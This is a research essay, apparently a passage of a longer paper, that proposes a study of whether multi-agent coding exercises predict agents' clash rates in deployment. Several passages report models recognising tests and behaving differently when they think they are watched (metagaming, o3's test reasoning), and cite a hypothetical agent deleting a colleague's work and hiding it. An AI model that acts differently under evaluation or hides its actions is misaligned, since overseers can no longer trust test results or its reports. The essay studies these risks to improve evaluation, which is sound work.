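| Measure | Standard tests | Simulated deployment | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels the transcript a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | Within 2.6-fold of real traffic | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | Within 2.6-fold of real traffic | 0.12% |

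*The second row covers only standard tests of alignment, meaning tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.*

Replayed conversations therefore seem almost as natural to the model as real ones. But this was a favourable case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas in a forecast the earlier replies come from another model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that who wrote a conversation affects whether models identify it as a test, even after another model regenerated some of the last messages. A candidate from one company that continues another company's logs might detect the change in style.

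*EvalDetectBench* also found that 12 models could tell tests from real use fairly well. Given one transcript of each kind, they would rate the test as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time. The newest model from each of three large companies did better than that company's older models.

A model's written remarks about being tested give only a minimum estimate of its awareness. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares such remarks in safety tests with those in deployment traffic and finds similar rates in all but one test. It notes, however, that a model that makes no such remarks may still be aware. According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra wrote about being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra puts less of its reasoning into words.

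Models that recognise a test do not always change their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they thought they were being observed. However, OpenAI found that reasoning about being tested affected how often its o3 model misbehaved in alignment tests.

For a developer choosing between models, the harm done by test awareness depends on whether it affects all of them equally. If every candidate hides half as many mistakes in the test as it does at work, the forecast rates will be too low but the ranking will be right. If only the most capable candidates behave better when tested, the test can favour the wrong one. Some awareness may be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many serious risks arise only in tasks that models probably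 don't yet perform, which gives a model good reason to suspect a test. A group scenario built around an unusual conflict could have the same problem, while one based on the purchasing team's ordinary orders would arouse less suspicion.

### Records of agents working together

Few public records show deployed agents working with one another, and the most detailed comes from a small shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment with Andon Labs in which an agent called Claudius sold snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff. Claudius had worked alone in the first phase, but in the second it had a manager agent, Seymour Cash, and a colleague, Clothius, that made custom clothing.

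The shop became more profitable, but the manager may not have been the reason. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, neither agent realised that US law forbids such contracts, and a staff member had to stop them. Anthropic thinks Clothius was more useful than the manager, partly because its job was clearly separate.

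Andon Labs' Vending-Bench is a simulated counterpart to this shop. IntuitionLabs notes that leading models earned thousands of dollars on average in the simulation, compared with $844 for a human baseline, while staff talked the real Claudius into giveaways and discounts that led to large losses. The comparison is loose, because the simulation results came from other models and the staff were trying to trick the agent. Anthropic also changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the number of agents between the two phases of the real shop, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Anthropic concluded that simulations like Vending-Bench "only get you so far".

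Other records have similar gaps. Fortune (2026) describes a shop and a café that Andon Labs opened, each run by a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) collects posts from a social network where independent operators deploy their own agents. The archive covers many more agents than the two businesses use, but posting on a social network has little in common with working together on a job.

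None of these records links an agent's score in a group test to its later behaviour in deployment, so it is still unknown how well group evaluations predict that behaviour. Andon Labs could probably make a first comparison most easily, since it runs both a simulation with competing agents and real businesses. But a handful of shops would involve too few models for a useful correlation.

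## How a validation study would be run

The study proposed here, which nobody has run, would test whether a group exercise improves forecasts of how often an agent's work clashes with that of other agents and people. Software projects could provide enough models for the study, which Andon Labs' few shops cannot. Coding agents from several companies already work alongside people in thousands of repositories, the shared stores of a project's code, and software keeps a dated record of every change.

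An agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that the project can merge (accept) or reject. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular repositories. Of these, 79% were open at the same time as another pull request from an agent. When the researchers tried to merge a sample of overlapping pairs, the text conflicted in 20% of pairs from the same agent product and 42% of pairs from different products. Only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs came from different products, so a realistic exercise would mostly have an agent work alongside copies of itself. The dataset ends in July 2025, and researchers should check whether the share of pairs from different products has changed.

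### The criterion

The criterion is the agent's clash rate, the share of its pull requests that pass their tests alone but fail when combined with other work open at the same time. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one agent adds a cache that stores recently used prices and another adds a way to update many prices at once. Each change works alone, but the bulk update skips the cache, so a customer can see an old price. To detect clashes, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each change alone and on the two together, and count only the failures that appear when the changes are combined. In an earlier version, they ran fewer tests on the separate changes, so faults already present in one change looked like clashes.

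Researchers should save each pull request as the agent first submits it. Xia and colleagues had agents redo pairs of tasks from pull requests that the Django software project had merged, and found a clash in only one of 834 runs. They suggest that development and review had already made those tasks compatible. A study that looked only at merged code might therefore find almost no clashes to predict.

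Researchers should also test every overlapping pair of pull requests, including pairs that edit different files. In a sample from *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026), 47% of text conflicts were between pull requests that changed different files. Each clash counts against whoever opened the later pull request, since they could have looked at the earlier one. This rule is crude, but it treats every candidate alike.

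Tests miss some faults, so a second criterion is the share of merged pull requests that need a fix within 30 days. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found that 4.5% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, and half of the fixes came within a week. In the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's. This measure also counts ordinary bugs, so a group exercise should predict it less well than it predicts clashes.

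Researchers have to settle the definitions and the analysis before any results come in. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, used 22 defensible analyses to compare how soon developers modified code from the agent Devin and code from people. Devin's code was modified sooner in 15 of the 22 when they treated lines of code as independent, but in only three when they allowed for similarity between lines in the same repository, which is no more than shuffled labels would produce.

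### Four forecasts

The study compares four forecasts of each agent's clash rate. Each one keeps the information in the row above and adds something.

| Forecast | Information added | What an improvement would show |
|---|---|---|
| Previous rate | The clash rate of the repository's former agent | |
| Benchmark | Scores on fixed questions about coding and general knowledge | General ability helps to predict clashes |
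| Solo | One agent carries out several requests in a working repository | Watching an agent act adds information |
| Group | The same requests, divided among three agents, with a simulated maintainer | Watching it work with others adds more |

The previous rate comes first because it takes almost no effort to calculate and, as OpenAI found with its simulated deployments, is hard to beat. The solo test has to come before the group exercise because both show whether a model can use tools and edit files over many steps. Without the solo test, researchers could credit the group setting with value that comes from watching an agent act at all.

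*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that would suit this comparison. It contains 155 pairs of requests for changes to the same code. In 85 of these pairs, the obvious solutions conflict but a joint solution exists. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62% of the conflicting pairs when it received both requests. Two agents that each received one request and didn't know about each other solved 16%. Letting them exchange messages through a shared file raised this only to 20–22%. The test has only two agents, so the proposed study adds a third agent and a maintainer to make it a group evaluation.

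Whether the group score would add to a forecast depends partly on how closely it follows the solo score. Mediratta and colleagues also tested six combinations of three open-weight models and two scaffolds. On the conflicting pairs, the rank correlation between solo and group results was .60 when the agents didn't know about each other and .87 when they were told to synchronise through a shared file. Three models are too few for a reliable estimate, but a group exercise with good communication may overlap more with the solo test and so add less to the forecast.

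#### Equal testing budgets

A group run costs more than a solo run, and a test with a larger budget can look better just because more runs make its scores less noisy. Suppose the solo test and the group exercise would both have a validity of .40 with perfect measurement, and a single run of either has a reliability of .05. The expected validity is then .29 with 20 runs per agent and .35 with 60. A study that used 20 solo runs and 60 group runs per agent would find an advantage for the group exercise that came only from the extra runs.

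The solo and group forecasts should therefore cost the same. If a group run costs as much as three solo runs, the solo forecast could use 240 solo runs per model, and the group forecast could use 132 solo runs and 36 group runs. Researchers should also report how much adding the 36 group runs to all 240 solo runs improves the forecast, because this shows whether the group runs provide any information that the solo runs don't.

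### From pilot to follow-up

The study would have six steps:

1. Give 20 models the solo test and the group exercise as a pilot, to estimate how much the scores overlap.
2. Test every model in the study on the same budget, using 12 group scenarios with three runs of each.
3. Assign models to repositories at random, with about 20 repositories per model.
4. Freeze the four forecasts, together with the data, the grading instructions and the scoring code.
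5. Skip the first week after deployment, collect pull requests for six weeks, then wait 30 days for fixes.
6. Compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

The pilot could show that the rest of the study is not worth running. If the solo test has a validity of .50 and correlates at .90 with the group exercise, the group exercise needs a validity of about .55 to add .05 to the explained variance. If the correlation is .60, it needs about .48. Researchers could agree to stop if the correlation exceeds .90. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* includes a similar rule for its planned study, under which a pilot correlation above .95 between agents' ranks on original and held-out tasks would weaken the paper's main claim.

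Freezing the data is as important as freezing the forecasts. After seeing the outcomes for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found they had entered one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error moved their simulation from slightly better on average than the previous model's rates to slightly worse, though neither difference was statistically significant. A second team should check the inputs before anyone sees the results.

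Researchers would test the forecasts on new models by leaving out one model family at a time, as Gevers and Daelemans did. They would separately leave out one scaffold at a time, as *EarlyEval* (2026) does when predicting agents' test results. Otherwise a forecast might work only because the researchers had already seen the same model or scaffold elsewhere.

Each forecast receives a penalty for how surprising it makes the outcome. If an agent has K clashes in N pull requests and the forecast rate was p, then

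penalty = −[K·ln(p) + (N − K)·ln(1 − p)] / N

Williams and colleagues used this rule. For an agent with 9 clashes in 200 pull requests, the penalty is .184 for a forecast of 4%, .193 for 8%, and .217 for 1%, so the falsely reassuring forecast gets the largest penalty. Researchers should also report the share of variance that each forecast explains, because a developer choosing between models mainly needs to know which will do better.

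### How many models the study needs

A correlation of .40 across 41 independent models has a 95% interval of about .11 to .63, so the test could be nearly useless or very good. Measuring the improvement from a new test takes even more models. For a regression that gains one predictor, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain is roughly

number of models = 7.85 × (1 − R² of the full forecast) / added R²

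If the full forecast explains .30 of the variance, including .05 from the group exercise, the study needs 7.85 × .70 / .05, or about 110 models. This is a minimum, because forecasts for models outside the fitted data are less accurate.

Those 110 models also have to be independent, but models from one family share much of their training and sometimes a starting model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models that descended from only six separately trained ones. It also confirmed that Mistral's Miqu-70B was not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B, so models from different companies can share an origin.

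A standard formula estimates how many independent models a sample is worth:

effective number = number of models / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here m is the number of models per family, and ρ is the correlation between family members' test scores multiplied by the correlation between the parts of their outcomes that the other predictors don't explain. The 41 models that Kumar and colleagues tested average 3.4 per family. If both correlations are .70, ρ is .49 and the 41 models provide as much information as about 19 independent models.

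| Independent models | 95% interval for a correlation of .40 | Chance of detecting an added R² of .05 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −.23 to .79 | 13% |
| 19 | −.07 to .72 | 19% |
| 41 | .11 to .63 | 38% |
| 110 | .23 to .55 | 80% |

Even models from different families can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

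#### More deployments of the same models

Testing each model on more repositories measures its clash rate more precisely but doesn't increase the number of models. Nobody has published a clash rate under the definition used here, so this example assumes that it averages 4.5% and that models' true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. With 200 pull requests per model, the measured rates have a reliability of only .32, so a test with a true validity of .50 would have an expected correlation of .28 with them. With 2,000 pull requests per model (100 in each of 20 repositories), the reliability rises to .82 and the expected correlation to .45. But with 41 independent models, the interval around .45 still runs from .17 to .67.

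Varying the agents' roles and tools shows how widely a forecast applies. In tests by Mediratta and colleagues, GLM 5.3 Flash did best of the three open-weight models in the Claude Code scaffold, solving 71% of the conflicting pairs when working alone. In the Codex scaffold it did worst, at 60%, because the other two improved by about 20 points. A study that used only one scaffold might lead companies that use the other to choose the wrong model. Testing the three models in both scaffolds doubles the number of agents to six, but the study still covers only three models.

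One study is unlikely to detect a small benefit from group exercises. With 41 independent models, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an added R² of about .13. Detecting smaller gains would require several studies that use the same criterion and exercises and add new model families as companies release them.

### Rare failures

Some failures matter even if they almost never happen, such as an agent deleting a colleague's work and hiding it. If a failure has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to .05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. After 36 group runs with no such failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 8%.

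Lowering this bound takes a lot of running time when exercises are long. If some failure never appeared in 120 four-hour runs, the number Anthropic used per model in its experiment with incompatible tasks, the bound would be 2.5%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take 3,000 runs, or 12,000 hours for each model. Repeating one scenario 3,000 times would establish the bound only for that scenario.

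Some failures are also too rare to serve as a criterion during the follow-up. If an agent causes a serious incident once in 10,000 pull requests, it has an 82% chance of causing none in 2,000. Most models would cause no incidents, so there would be almost no differences between them to predict. Even with about 700,000 messages, Williams and colleagues could expect to find a new kind of misconduct only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of them, and that assumes their audit would catch anything that appeared ten times.

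If developers know how often a risky situation arises, they can estimate the rate of a rare failure by multiplying that frequency by the agent's failure rate in exercises that simulate the situation. Suppose one pull request in 500 involves conflicting instructions, and the agent overwrites a colleague's work in 20% of exercises about such conflicts. The estimated rate is 1/500 × 0.20, or one in 2,500 pull requests. Developers then need only enough runs to estimate the 20%, but the overall estimate will be wrong if the agent behaves differently in real conflicts.

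### What could spoil the study

Companies deploy only the models they approve, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. Individual pull requests are selected in the same way. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), projects merged 83% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 43% of those from GitHub Copilot, so a study of merged work would leave out 17% of Codex's pull requests and 57% of Copilot's. Counting every pull request from its first submission avoids this. To learn about rejected models, companies would have to let some of them work in low-risk repositories, with a person approving every change. The companies would get weaker code and have more of it to review. Correcting statistically for range restriction is easier but requires assumptions about models that nobody observed in deployment.

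Agents can also change during the follow-up. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that a deployed agent's performance shifted even when the record showed no new release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misconduct varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because of updates to system prompts. Companies should keep the model, instructions and tools fixed for the eleven weeks and run the same small set of tests every week to catch hidden changes. They would have to go without improvements during that time, except for urgent security fixes. The graders must stay the same too, because a changing mix of reviewers hid real progress in *Reliability of AI Agents*.

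A correct forecast can look wrong if someone acts on it. A manager who learns that an agent is likely to cause clashes may add a reviewer or tell the agents to share their plans. In a controlled test in *Before the Pull Request* (2026), shared task records cut the proportion of completed work that duplicated a teammate's from 78% to zero. Safeguards also change for other reasons. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

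Researchers could keep the forecasts secret from the teams and hold the coordination tools constant. But then they would knowingly leave some teams with a risky agent, so the study should cover only work that people can easily undo. An independent monitor should be able to stop a deployment.

Finally, developers may train models on published exercises. Mediratta and colleagues took one request in every pair from SWE-Bench Pro, a public benchmark, so a model trained on that benchmark could score higher without coordinating any better in deployment. The main remedy is to keep the exercises secret until the study ends and write new ones for the next. A check that takes less work is to repeat a test with newly named functions that the model could not have memorised, as Xia and colleagues did. Writing new exercises is slow, though AI can help. People wrote 27 of the 155 pairs in Mediratta and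 colleagues' test, and GPT 5.6 Sol generated the other 128 from those examples. Outsiders cannot inspect secret exercises, so an independent body would have to hold and check them.

### When a group exercise is worth the cost

More accurate forecasts save money only if they lead a company to choose a better model. If test scores and clash rates roughly follow a bell curve, picking the best of six models by a forecast with validity R gives a clash rate about 1.27 × R standard deviations better than picking at random. The value of adding a group exercise is therefore

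saving = 1.27 × (R with exercise − R without) × standard deviation of clash rates × pull requests × cost per clash

Suppose the standard deviation is one percentage point, a clash costs $500 to repair, and a group exercise for all six candidates costs $20,000.

| R² without exercise | R² with exercise | Clashes avoided per 10,000 pull requests | Pull requests needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
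| .25 | .30 | 6 | 66,000 |
| .05 | .20 | 28 | 14,000 |

A company should pay for the exercise as a forecast only if it expects to give the model more work than the last column shows before replacing it. It should use the lower end of the interval for the added R² as well as the best estimate. If that lower end is zero, more solo tests or a gradual release are safer ways to spend the money.

A group exercise can also be worth running to discover failures, even if it can't predict how often they happen. Xia and colleagues built 36 tasks in which another contributor changed a function that the agent's work depended on. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, produced a clash in 97% of runs. The researchers designed the tasks to cause clashes, so that figure doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary work. But the exercise did reveal a weakness, and a likely remedy is a short message describing the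 other change, which prevented the clash in 82% of runs.

Finding a failure takes far fewer runs than forecasting how often it will occur. If a scenario provokes a failure 30% of the time, ten runs have a 97% chance of revealing it, even if it occurs only once in 10,000 ordinary tasks. Such scenarios are worth running when the failure would be serious, can occur only among several parties, and is something the developer could fix or guard against. Developers should keep them out of the score they use for forecasting, because the average failure rate across scenarios chosen for their failures doesn't estimate the rate in deployment.

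If the purchasing team places 5,000 orders a year and a mistake there costs as much as a clash, the larger gain in the table would save only about $7,000 a year. A $20,000 exercise would then pay for itself as a forecast only if the company kept the same model for about three years. Ten runs in which only the candidate is told about a late delivery would cost much less, and if the candidate does not report it in any one of them, the company can require suppliers to notify the manager directly.
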